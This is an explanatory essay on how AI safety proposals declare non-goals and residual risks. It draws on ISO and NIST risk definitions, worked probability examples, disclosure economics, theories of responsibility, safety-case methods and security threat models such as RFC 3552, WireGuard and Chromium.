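# Declaring non-goals and residual risks in AI safety proposals, and what follows

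## What non-goals and residual risks are

An AI safety proposal, such as a research agenda, company policy or draft law, sets out how to prevent some harm from artificial intelligence. Hardly any proposal covers every harm, and many authors state what they leave out and how much danger they expect to remain. A non-goal is any risk, actor, use or stage of development that the authors place outside the proposal's scope, with or without giving a reason. A residual risk is one that remains after the safeguards are in place.

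The two are easy to confuse with each other, and with assumptions and limitations. Suppose a company is about to open a chatbot to the public and publishes this invented plan:

> We aim to stop people from using the chatbot to make poison gas. We are not trying to prevent unfair answers about job applicants. We assume nobody outside the company obtains a copy of the model. We tested our filter only on English requests. The filter stops 90% of cases, which leaves a 0.2% chance of a serious poisoning each year.

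The line about job applicants states a non-goal, a problem that the authors say they are not trying to solve, though a reader might expect them to. The term is used in software planning, and *Design Docs at Google*, an essay on how that company's engineers plan programs, describes non-goals as things that "could reasonably be goals" but that the designers have chosen not to pursue. The essay's example is ACID compliance, a set of guarantees that keep a database's records correct even when a transaction fails halfway. Designers who decide not to promise these guarantees can still keep them if their design happens to provide them without hindering the real goals. A non-goal is therefore something the designers may still achieve, not something they must avoid. A negatively worded goal, such as "the chatbot should not help poisoners", is still a goal.

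The sentence about copies of the model is an assumption, a claim about the world that may be false. Someone who stole the model could run it without the filter, and the 0.2% would no longer apply. The English-only testing is a limitation, because the authors wanted to know how well the filter works but have evidence only for English. The 0.2% is the residual risk, which they expect to remain even if nobody steals the model and the filter works as well in Hindi as in English.

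The labels are easy to swap. The company could have written that requests in other languages are out of scope, or that it assumes its users write in English, and the filter would have the same hole. But a critic can respond to a limitation by running more tests and to an assumption by looking up who the users are, while a non-goal with no reason attached leaves very little to check. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline on risk management (ISO, 2018), asks analysts to document their assumptions, their exclusions and the limits of their techniques, and to tell decision-makers about them.

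### From inherent risk to acceptance

The 0.2% comes from a short calculation. Say that without any filter the chance of a serious poisoning is 2% a year. That is the inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards. The filter stops 90% of cases and lets 10% through:

2% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.2%

The filter reduces the chance of a poisoning from one in fifty each year to one in five hundred. Over ten years, if nothing else changes, the chance of at least one poisoning is about 2% with the filter and 18% without it. These figures assume that the filter catches 90% of attempts, a rate the company measured in English. If half of the attempts came in other languages and the filter caught only half of those, it would let through 30% of all attempts, and the residual risk would be 0.6% a year.

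Whether this risk is tolerable depends on more than its probability. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. A company also needs a limit to compare the result with, preferably one set beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. If the poisoning killed someone and the nuclear limit applied to chatbots, 0.2% a year would be twenty times the maximum.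 AI companies mostly work without such figures and rely on capability thresholds. These are levels of model ability at which a company's framework, its published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, calls for stronger safeguards.

Risk acceptance is the decision, by a named person or body, to go ahead despite the residual risk. The ISO vocabulary of risk terms, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines it more loosely as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Its notes add that an organisation can accept a risk without having done anything about it, and that accepted risks stay under monitoring and review. A "risk owner" is the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Under ISO 31000, organisations should identify their risk owners. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives responsibility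 for these decisions to an organisation's executives. The company in the invented plan reports the 0.2% but names no owner for it, so on paper nobody has accepted it.

Marginal risk, a separate quantity, is the risk one developer adds, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. Suppose rival chatbots already give poisoners most of the help they need, so the yearly chance of an attack is 2.0% without the new release and 2.1% with it. The marginal risk is then 0.1 percentage points. Twenty such releases would double the total, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which companies measure each new model against a baseline that earlier models have already raised.

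### Why an excluded risk is not a residual risk

The standard definition of residual risk, which NIST takes from ISO, is "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means any process that modifies a risk. NIST wants providers of AI systems to document this risk so that they think through the dangers of releasing the product and so that end users know what might happen to them. The *AI RMF Core* adds downstream acquirers, such as a shop that buys the chatbot for its own website. ISO includes a wider audience of "decision makers and other stakeholders", and wants the organisation to keep the remaining risk under review and treat it further where appropriate. None of this is binding, since NIST's guide is voluntary and ISO 31000 is a set of guidelines. NIST's guide also does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. NIST is revising its text, and ISO is preparing a third edition of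 its own.

NIST also has a second, different definition. In the *AI RMF Core*, it defines residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". That definition includes the unfair answers about job applicants, since nobody has mitigated them. The ISO definition excludes them because it covers only risk that remains after treatment, and they have not been treated. ISO's terms are also unclear about what counts as treatment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes "retaining the risk by informed decision", so a company that studied the unfair answers and decided to accept them would have treated the risk without changing anything. Ziosi and colleagues avoid this problem by referring only to mitigation, from which they exclude transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm.

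The narrower sense is more useful here. The 0.2% figure is based on a safeguard, a test and an estimate, and a critic can challenge any of them. For the line about job applicants, the company neither tried nor tested a safeguard and, as often happens with exclusions, made no estimate. A reader who doesn't separate the two may take 0.2% for the chance that anything at all goes wrong.

NIST says that failure to measure a risk does not imply that it is high or low, and it wants organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Even a careful estimate of residual risk may be incomplete, because residual risk can include risks nobody has identified, as the ISO vocabulary notes.

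### Three reasons for leaving a risk out

Authors who explain an exclusion tend to say that the risk is small, that someone else is better placed to deal with it, or that nobody knows how to address it. A reader can check each of these claims in a different way.

Calling a residual risk small requires an estimate of its size, or at least an upper limit, and later incidents can prove the claim wrong. An author who has not measured the risk at all has no basis for the claim.

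A proposal may leave a problem out because someone else is better placed to handle it, and readers can check that claim by looking at what the other party is doing. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. For its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They state in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and they name a United Nations scientific panel on AI among the bodies that consider broader concerns. This declaration is better than most because readers can see what was dropped and where to look for it, but it is incomplete. They list the broader concerns as human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so anyone worried about copyright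 or the environment has to check with the panel whether it covers them. Google DeepMind makes a similar choice on a larger scale when it sorts AI risks into four areas and concentrates its technical work on two.

Naming another party is also not enough to transfer a risk to them. ISO's term for passing on part of a risk is "risk sharing", which its definition says requires an "agreed distribution", so the other party has to know and consent. According to the ISO vocabulary, how much of the risk is transferred can depend on how clear and reliable the arrangement is.

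"Nobody knows how to address it" is a claim about the state of knowledge, so a single working method would refute it. This reason differs from the other two because a risk that nobody can treat may well be the largest one in the document. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should therefore record a risk that has no treatment and keep it under ongoing review. Ziosi and colleagues caution that where their catalogue lists few unsolved problems, the area may be so poorly understood that nobody can yet state what is wrong, and readers should not conclude that it is in good order or unimportant.

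Some exclusions rest on none of the three. Ziosi and colleagues leave out monitoring, communication and record-keeping "to keep the scope manageable", and say that later versions may include them. This reason is honest and probably sensible in a long paper, but it concerns the authors' time, and readers learn nothing from it about the risk.

### Six questions for any declaration

The definitions and reasons above boil down to six questions that a reader can put to any exclusion or residual risk.

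1. What is left out? ISO 31000 lists "specific inclusions and exclusions" among the things to consider when defining scope. It also tells organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, so the list of known risks should be longer than the list of risks they plan to treat.
2. Why? The answer should be one of the three reasons, or a frank admission of convenience.
3. How large is it? An estimate will do, or a range, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it.
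4. Who has it instead? This calls for a name and some sign that the named party agrees.
5. Who accepts it? The person or body needs the authority to stop the project, since otherwise the acceptance is a formality.
6. What would reopen it? A reopening condition is a stated event or measurement that would bring an excluded risk back into scope. *Document Intentional Non Goals*, a note of advice for software developers, recommends recording such a signal next to the rejected idea and the reason for rejecting it.

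The chatbot company's line about job applicants answers only the first question. A fuller version might run:

> We are not trying to prevent unfair answers about job applicants, because the firms that use the chatbot for hiring can test it on their own vacancies. In 1,000 trial answers we found 12 that favoured one sex. The firms have agreed in their contracts to run the tests. Our head of product accepts the risk until the tests begin. We will take responsibility for the problem again if any firm reports that more than 3% of answers are unfair.

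The company still has done nothing about the unfair answers, but an outsider can now object to a specific number. At a firm that screens 50,000 applicants a year, 12 in 1,000 is 600 people, and a critic may well think that is too many to leave unaddressed until the tests begin.

The same note advises against listing a non-goal for every ordinary omission. A non-goal is worth listing when a reader would otherwise mistake a deliberate choice for an oversight. Listing non-goals may also help a proposal's authors. *Design docs*, a companion piece to the essay on Google, says the purpose of listing goals and non-goals is "to encourage thinking about them".

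Other fields address the same questions in their own documents. Security engineers write threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, how, and which of these threats a defence should stop. Governments publish regulatory impact assessments, which analyse the expected costs and benefits of proposed rules. In these assessments, the closest counterpart to an excluded risk with no estimate is an unquantified effect, a cost or benefit that officials name but give no number.

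### Two rival answers

Even when a declaration answers all six questions, its effect on the people who write and read it is uncertain. One view is that declarations improve the division of work, because each group says where its effort stops, others see the gap, and somebody with the right skills or powers fills it. The opposing view is that they license neglect. Licensing occurs when an admission or a good deed makes later neglect feel or look more acceptable. On this view, writers who admit a gap feel that they have dealt with it, and readers credit them for candour and stop asking about it.

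The two views imply different outcomes for the job applicants. If the first is right, the hiring firms start testing, or an outside researcher takes up the problem, sooner than if the company had said nothing. If the second is right, the company's engineers stop thinking about unfair answers once the sentence is published, and a spokesman points to the plan when a journalist asks about them. Either outcome should be compared with what would have happened without the declaration, because everyone might have ignored the risk anyway.

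## Theoretical arguments for and against declaring exclusions

Whether a declaration helps depends on why the problem was going unsolved. A numerical example helps distinguish the possible reasons. Suppose that solving a safety problem is worth 10 and takes effort equivalent to 3 on the same scale, and that either of two research groups could solve it alone.

### Three variants of one example

Two groups may both neglect a problem because each mistakenly believes the other is working on it. Suppose each would gain 10 from a solution, whoever finds it, and working on the problem takes effort worth 3. If both stay silent about their plans and each thinks it 80% likely that the other is working on the problem, each expects its own work to add only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so neither works. If one declares the problem a non-goal and the other believes it, the other expects its work to add the full 10 and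 does the work. The declaration only has to lower the other group's estimate from 80% to below 70%, because at 70% the expected gain equals the effort.

The group that declares gets 10 without doing any work, so both would like to declare first. If they declare at the same time, each knows that the other hasn't started and hopes that it will do the work. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetric equilibrium, each group works with a probability of 70%, because waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, the same as working. The problem stays unsolved 9% of the time, and 49% of the time both groups wastefully do the same work. If neither had declared, however, the problem was certain to stay unsolved.

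**Weak incentives.** In this case, each group captures only 2 of the 10, and the rest goes to the public. Since 2 is less than 3, a group won't work even when it is certain that nobody else will. A declaration gives the other group accurate information but doesn't change its decision. A grant of a little more than 1 would, and a funder who cares about the whole 10 might learn from the declaration where to spend the money. This is a fair defence of declaring, but it depends on there being such a funder.

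**Useful blame.** The group still captures only 2, but it would receive 4 in blame, say from angry customers, if it neglected the problem. Working is worth 2 + 4 = 6 to it, which exceeds 3, so it works. Now suppose the group publishes a non-goal, readers accept the exclusion as legitimate, and the blame falls to 0.5. Working is then worth only 2.5, so an honest declaration has led the group to stop. It would have kept working if the blame had stayed above 1, for example at 1.5.

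Declaring a non-goal therefore corrects misinformation but doesn't strengthen weak incentives, and it can remove useful blame. It could also increase blame, because a group that has named a risk and published its size can't later claim that it didn't know. Much of the theory about declarations concerns which of these numbers they change, and in which direction.

### What readers infer from silence

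The mistaken-belief variant works only if people take silence as a sign that someone is working on the problem. Economists who study disclosure usually assume a more suspicious audience. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A suspicious buyer wonders which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

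Grossman and Milgrom worked out the consequences of such suspicion in separate papers in 1981. Suppose three companies have residual risks of 0.1%, 0.4% and 1% a year, and each can prove its figure. A customer knows the three figures but not which company has which, so if all three keep quiet, the customer assumes the average, 0.5%, for each. The safest company therefore gains by publishing. The customer then assumes 0.7% for the other two, so the company with 0.4% publishes too, and the customer can infer that the last one has 1%. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI safety proposals, nobody would need to ask for declarations, because authors with small gaps would declare them voluntarily and readers would assume the worst about everyone else.

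*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) sums up the strict conditions this argument needs: disclosure has to be free, and the audience has to know that the sender has the information. Jovanovic and Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s what happens when disclosure has a cost. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as a 0.35-percentage-point rise in its apparent risk would. The safest company still publishes, because doing so lowers its apparent risk by 0.4 points. The middle company would gain only 0.3 points, so it stays quiet, and customers can't tell it from the worst.

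Dye (1985) found another obstacle to unravelling. When some senders may have no information, a company that measured 1% can pass for one that measured nothing. A company with no measurements also can't prove that it has none, and this kind of uncertainty stops unravelling in the models that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines senders who favour uncertainty, meaning that they never strictly gain from revealing exactly what they are. A company whose customers would rather not think about poisonings may be in that position. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found in the laboratory that real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires.

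Defenders of declarations can argue that because readers can infer so little from silence, a plain statement adds a lot. But admitting a gap is weak evidence that an author is unusually honest. In the model of *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), uncertainty about the sender's disclosure costs can lead to systematic disclosure of unfavourable news. An author who admits a gap may simply have had little to lose by doing so at the time.

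These models also fit non-goals poorly. Grossman and Milgrom assumed evidence that the audience can check, such as an audited account or a test result. That assumption suits residual risks fairly well, but "We are not trying to solve this" is a statement about intentions, which are harder to check. In the mistaken-belief variant, a group has a reason to say this even if it would quietly start work if the other group didn't. Budgets and staff lists would be better evidence of what a group intends.

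### Who answers for the gap

"Someone else will do it" can be a forecast, as in the first variant, but people also use it as an excuse. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses it as part of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. Thompson rejects the excuse because, if it is valid for one person, it is valid for all the others, and then no one is responsible. The two groups in the example couldn't use it anyway, since either could have solved the problem alone.

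Thompson also accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and holds executives responsible for mistakes they did not specifically foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. A written exclusion is good evidence that its authors knew about the risk. By Thompson's standards, declaring one should therefore usually leave them more exposed to blame, the opposite of the fall from 4 to 0.5, though ordinary readers may judge differently.

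He adds that responsibility depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. Nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm" of the Gulf oil spill, but one can ask who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, an exclusion such as "we do not address societal harms" gives a critic nobody to question, while "we have not tested answers about job applicants" identifies a team and a missing test.

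In one of Thompson's cases, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 declared a non-goal in its report: "Our aim has not been to assign individual blame." It said it wanted to give the fullest possible account and identify lessons. Thompson finds this puzzling, because a full account would seem to require looking at what individuals did. One of the co-chairs later gave what Thompson considers the likelier reason, that a list of culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. Critics, including families of the victims, still objected to the omission, and they could learn little from the published reason about why the commission had excluded individual blame.

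Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance whose specific job is to watch for structural faults and recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. He wants them to be independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that these requirements conflict, since the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it.

Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, offer a more formal argument for naming someone, which is also the best reply to the useful-blame variant. In their model, a team's project succeeds only if at least two members contribute. The manager sees whether it succeeded but not who contributed, and she doesn't want to punish an innocent person. If she declares the whole team responsible and the project fails, she can't tell who should have contributed, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. Naming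 one person solves the problem only if the manager can't blame the others. Otherwise the naming isn't binding, and responsibility diffuses as before.

On this view, the drop in the declaring group's blame from 4 to 0.5 may be worthwhile. If the other group formally takes over the problem and faces a blame of 4 for neglecting it, that group will work on it for the same reason the first one did. But the mechanism requires conditions like those in Li and Schnedler, where a manager can give or withhold bonuses and team members are willing to help whoever takes charge. AI companies, universities and regulators have no common manager. A non-goal that names no successor also supplies only half of the mechanism, because it reduces its author's blame without making anyone else responsible for the problem.

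The sociologist Ulrich Beck was more pessimistic about divided responsibility. *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) explains his term "organised irresponsibility" as a system in which people collectively produce and distribute risks but avoid answering for them. C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951 for the anonymous power of large organisations. Beck extended the idea to law, where it is almost impossible to prosecute anyone for damage that nobody can trace to a single person or organisation.

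The worry is that exclusions can form a circle, with each party leaving a risk to the next. For example, a chatbot developer might leave the risk of unfair hiring answers to the firms that use the product. The firms leave it to the regulator, who leaves it to the developer because only the developer can retrain the model. Each declaration gives a sensible reason and names an owner, so a reader who checks one document at a time will find nothing wrong, even though no one has accepted responsibility for the risk.

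One reply is that declarations make the ring visible. Anyone who compares the three documents can see the gap, whereas there would be nothing to compare if the organisations had declared nothing. But someone has to make the comparison and have the power to act on it. According to *Ulrich Beck has died* (2015), a tribute to his work, Beck wanted to transform the institutions so that organised irresponsibility could become "a sort of democratic accountability".

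Writing about a fatal 2007 accident at the ThyssenKrupp plant in Turin, Galantino also argues that singling out a dangerous person or group ignores everyone else's share of responsibility and does not challenge the myth that organisations can control every factor. This is a warning for those who, like Thompson, want individuals named, because a named risk owner could become a convenient culprit in the same way. Organised irresponsibility is hard to test as a general theory because almost any disaster without a culprit seems to fit it, but the ring is easier to look for.

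### Ignorance as an asset, and work that nobody does

A group that fears blame can also choose not to find out about risks. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues that ignorance helps people command resources and deny liability after a crisis, contrary to the usual view that it only weakens an institution. Her case is the US Food and Drug Administration's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure.

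McGoey's argument that not knowing can be useful can support either side. Requiring authors to name a risk and estimate its size stops them from claiming ignorance later. But authors who anticipate this may avoid measuring anything that looks bad and write "nobody has measured this", which is true and looks candid. In the useful-blame variant, a group that suspects a large risk would be better off never testing for it.

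The best reply combines Thompson's rule on deliberate ignorance with disclosure theory's assumption of a suspicious audience. If an author could easily have measured a risk but didn't, readers should assume it is near the worst plausible value. NIST is right that unmeasured risks in general aren't necessarily high or low, but here readers are also judging an author who may have chosen not to measure. The rule will be unfair to some authors. Dye's result depends on outsiders being unable to distinguish ignorance from concealment, and current methods can't measure some AI risks.

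Other gaps never appear in a list of non-goals, because the people writing the list haven't thought of them or don't think they matter. Sociologists call such gaps "undone science". *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* quotes Scott Frickel and others, who define it as research that is "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" but that social movements or civil society organisations often consider worth doing. It is usually outsiders who notice the absence, for example when they look for studies of an industrial hazard and find none. A long and careful list of exclusions may make such gaps harder to notice, since readers may assume that anything unlisted has been dealt with.

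*From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* mentions that the research may go undone because it is unprofitable or too expensive, which is the weak-incentives variant. It also describes how medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected rare diseases, until patient associations drew medical, political and public attention to them. This suggests that naming a gap can bring in help. But these were organised groups with a strong interest in the outcome and knowledge of their own, and the article credits such groups with much more influence than unorganised members of the public. They could create consequences for politicians and scientists who neglected the problem, whereas a sentence in a scope section can at most give such a group something to quote.

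### How small exclusions add up

Suppose a reader finds twenty exclusions that their authors justified as small risks, each with a 0.5% chance of leading to serious harm, and suppose the harms are independent. The chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Twenty proposals could each truthfully declare a residual risk of one in two hundred and together leave a risk of almost one in ten. This resembles the "boiling frog" problem with marginal risk, except that the contributions are different dangers and may be spread across twenty documents. One argument for declaring residual risks is that nobody could add them up otherwise.

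If the harms are not independent, the chance that at least one happens can be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. It is 10% if no two can happen together, and 0.5% if they all have the same trigger, such as the theft of one model, so that either all twenty happen or none do. A common trigger does not reduce the expected number of harms, which is 0.1 in every case (20 × 0.005). It also means that all twenty would happen at once, when hospitals or security teams may be least able to cope.

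The estimates may also share an error. If the same optimistic method produced all twenty and the true figure for each is 1.5%, the total for independent harms rises from 9.5% to about 26%. This is probably more worrying than dependence between the harms themselves, because a reader can't detect it by studying how the harms interact.

Safety engineers have found that small doubts add up in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They caution that this calculation assumes the claims are independent and must all be true.

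In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, a recorded doubt has immediate consequences. As soon as a reviewer attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim resting on it count as unsupported. The developers must refute the doubt, change the argument or the system, or accept it as a residual doubt. To accept it, they must show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold of concern. An ordinary proposal has no comparable rule, so adding a non-goal need not weaken any of its conclusions.

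Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a residual risk "minor" if it is tolerable alone but might not be in large numbers ("10 might be OK, but not 100"). If each risk independently has a 0.5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 5% for ten risks and 39% for a hundred. The method lets developers leave minor risks in place only if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.

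Critics can object that adding up the risks from exclusions is often wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby partly agree. They no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use, including the ones Barrett and colleagues applied, because the formulas don't account for how the claims in an argument relate to each other. In one of their examples, three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence give an overall confidence of 55% on the most cautious formula and 99.7% if they independently support the same conclusion. Similarly, adding up the risks from exclusions is correct only if each gap can cause harm by itself. If harm requires two independent gaps to occur together, the chance is 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000.

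Another objection is that numbers can mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the O-ring seals in cold weather, while managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues had trouble estimating risk in the first place. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each residual doubt but apparently gives no method for making one, and they could see no convincing way to estimate the risk from a kind of cyberattack that nobody has yet seen.

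Assurance 2.0 is more limited in how it handles non-goals, because a doubt counts only if it bears on the argument for the main claim. Barrett and colleagues, for example, examined the claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and unfair answers to job applicants are no objection to that claim. The method imposes real discipline on residual risk, but whoever words the claim can still exclude anything they like.

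### Predictions to test

The three variants imply different patterns of work after a declaration.

| Why the problem is at risk of neglect | Declaring group's effort | Other groups' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each group wrongly believes another is on it | Stays at zero | Rises |
| Nobody gains enough from solving it | Stays at zero | Stays at zero unless someone pays |
| Blame was keeping the group at work | Falls | Unchanged unless another party accepts the job and the blame |

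A fall in the declaring group's own effort identifies licensing. The fact that nobody takes up a problem after a declaration is poor evidence of licensing, because weak incentives would produce the same result.

Documents can indicate why authors declare exclusions. Authors who want others to take over the excluded work have reason to specify the gap, its size and who should own it, while those who mainly want protection are better served by broad wording and referrals that nobody has accepted. Readers can also follow the referrals from one document to the next to see whether they reach an organisation that has taken on the work or lead back to an earlier document.

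If declarations improve the division of work, a problem should attract more papers and grants after a prominent group excludes it than similar problems that nobody mentioned. The comparison also needs figures from before the declaration, because authors may exclude topics they can see others already working on, in which case the later growth would have happened anyway.

Experiments can measure blame and effort directly by randomly assigning people to read about a declared or an undeclared gap, or to write an admission before deciding how much work to do. Case histories can show who was working on the risk before the exclusion was declared, who took it up afterwards, and whether officials cited the exclusion in their defence after something went wrong.

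## Security documents: threat models and scope statements

Security engineers routinely state what a system does not protect against, because a claim of security has no definite meaning until they specify the attacker. A messaging app that encrypts everything it sends protects a user from a stranger listening in on a café's wireless network, but not from a flatmate who picks up the unlocked phone. More defences would reduce the exclusions but not eliminate them. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) points out that nearly every system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough dedication and resources.

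### What the internet's guide requires

Requests for Comments (RFCs) are the documents that define how computers exchange data online, and each must have a section on security considerations. RFC 3552, by Rescorla and Korver, is a guide to writing that section. It says a threat model should state how much information, computing power and control of the system the attacker is assumed to have, and should explicitly rule out some threats.

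The guide's own model of the internet does both. Designers should assume that the attacker controls almost everything between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge messages undetected. They can generally assume that neither computer has been compromised, because protection is "extraordinarily difficult" once an attacker controls one of them. This is a mild version of "nobody knows how to address it", since the guide adds that a good design can still limit the damage.

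Authors must state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which in-scope attacks the protocol stops, and which in-scope attacks still work. They should also describe the residual risk to users or operators once the defences are in place. For an invented protocol that lets a phone unlock a front door, the section might run:

> A thief with the owner's unlocked phone is out of scope, because the lock cannot tell the thief from the owner. An eavesdropper who records the unlocking signal cannot reuse it, because each signal works only once. Someone who jams the radio can still keep the owner out. If a manufacturer generates the signals carelessly, a burglar may be able to predict the next one.

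The thief is excluded for a stated reason, jamming is an admitted weakness, and the careless manufacturer is a residual risk. A sceptic can test the remaining claim by recording a signal and playing it back.

The guide also limits what authors can omit without comment. They must consider eavesdropping, replayed messages, the insertion, deletion and modification of messages, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits secretly between the two parties. They must discuss use across the whole internet without firewalls, if only to explain why it is out of scope, because people often move protocols designed for closed networks onto the open internet later, and firewalls don't protect against insiders. Authors who rely on another protocol for security must specify what protection they expect from it.

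Whether a threat is in scope also depends on how much damage it could do. Designers normally ignore physical attacks on the computers at either end of a connection, but Rescorla and Korver want them to consider such attacks where the loss of one machine could cause widespread damage. This applies, for example, to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites.

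The guide's use of "residual risk" is closer to NIST's wide definition than to ISO's narrow one. It covers faulty implementations and weak ciphers, but also risks that the protocol doesn't address, such as denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable) on an underlying link. The guide doesn't call for a probability, an owner or a reopening condition.

Engineers have tried to revise it anyway. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a new version under the same title, which expired. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, challenged the assumption that both computers are sound. They argued that the machine at the other end may be malicious, or its owner's interests may differ from the user's. They proposed that designers assume only their own computer is sound and limit the damage the others can do. That draft also expired, but the exclusion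 hadn't stopped designers from working on the problem. Arkko and Farrell note that newer protocols such as TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, often limit the harm from a temporary break-in, for instance by deleting keys so that a later theft doesn't expose earlier messages.

### How well authors follow it

In *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019) measured security sections in 8,437 RFCs published over 49 years. The first such section, from 1990, read "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." A one-sentence rule made the section compulsory in 1993, and Rescorla and Korver's guide followed in 2003.

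| | Before the 1993 rule | Between the rule and the guide | After the 2003 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Average length of the section | 39 words | 170 words | 324 words |
| Share of ten security topics mentioned | 0.9% | 6.8% | 13% |

The rule can't fully explain the first jump, because the share of RFCs with a section rose from 0% to over 90% in the year before the rule appeared. Authors may have known it was coming, or it may have formalised an existing habit. Length and topic coverage improved only afterwards. The study has no comparison group, so growing general concern about security could explain some of that improvement.

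The topic score is also crude, since it comes from a keyword search. An average of 13% means that a section mentions 1.3 of the ten topics, but even a section that the guide reprints as a good example scores only two out of ten. A section of ordinary length can also be wrong. The 115-word section in RFC 8342, a 2018 standard for managing network settings, incorrectly states that the design has no security impact. Other researchers showed that the design made a denial-of-service attack possible, because the standard didn't specify who should clear inactive rules from a database.

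McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, compared the words in RFC security sections from 2003 to 2019 to see whether authors changed their wording after major security incidents. They found no significant rewording, though word counts could easily miss a change in reasoning. They also raised the possibility that some authors offer only "lip service" by pointing to another RFC's security section.

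The most important instruction for exclusions is to list out-of-scope attacks and explain them, but neither study checked whether authors do this. Whitaker and colleagues also didn't measure whether better sections lead to safer products, which they think would be very difficult, if not impossible, to establish.

### WireGuard's known limitations

WireGuard is a protocol for virtual private networks, which are encrypted tunnels between computers. WireGuard's *Known Limitations* has nine entries, and the one on hidden identities is a good example of stating precisely what an attacker needs and what he gains. An attacker who has recorded earlier connections and steals the private key of the computer that received them can work out who made the connections, but not what they sent. This claim is specific enough that a cryptographer could disprove it if it were false. The developers suggest changing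 keys to reduce the exposure.

The entry on deep packet inspection describes a true non-goal. Network operators, including state censors, use this technique to recognise and block certain kinds of traffic. WireGuard doesn't disguise its traffic because its developers think disguise belongs in separate software, "at a layer above", so that they can concentrate on solid encryption and a simple program. They also state that WireGuard isn't secure by default against quantum computers. They advise running a separate quantum-resistant key exchange and putting the resulting key into a slot that WireGuard already provides.

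Other entries are less useful or are not really limitations. The advice that no attacker should control the system clock is an assumption. The shortage of special chips for WireGuard's cipher concerns speed, and the developers say it causes no practical problem. The last entry mentions "a few issues" with routing loops but barely describes them.

Other people have worked on both of the larger gaps. An April 2026 post to WireGuard's mailing list, *WireGuard obfuscation & active probing*, names seven tools that disguise WireGuard traffic. Defenders of declarations would predict such work, but it has only partly closed the gap. According to the post, censors can detect most of these tools by sending test messages to a suspected server, although not with complete confidence. For the quantum gap, *A Tale of Two Worlds, a Formal Story of WireGuard Hybridization* (Lafourcade, Mahmoud and colleagues,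 2025) studies a variant with a quantum-resistant key exchange. Cryptographers generally worry about quantum computers, so this work might well have happened without the notice.

### Chromium's local attackers

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, sometimes receives reports that someone can compromise the browser by planting a malicious file on the computer or changing its settings. The *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that such attacks are outside Chromium's threat model because no application can defend against someone who has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's privileges. That person can alter the browser and read everything the user can read. The FAQ excludes infected machines for the same reason, even though the attacker may be remote.

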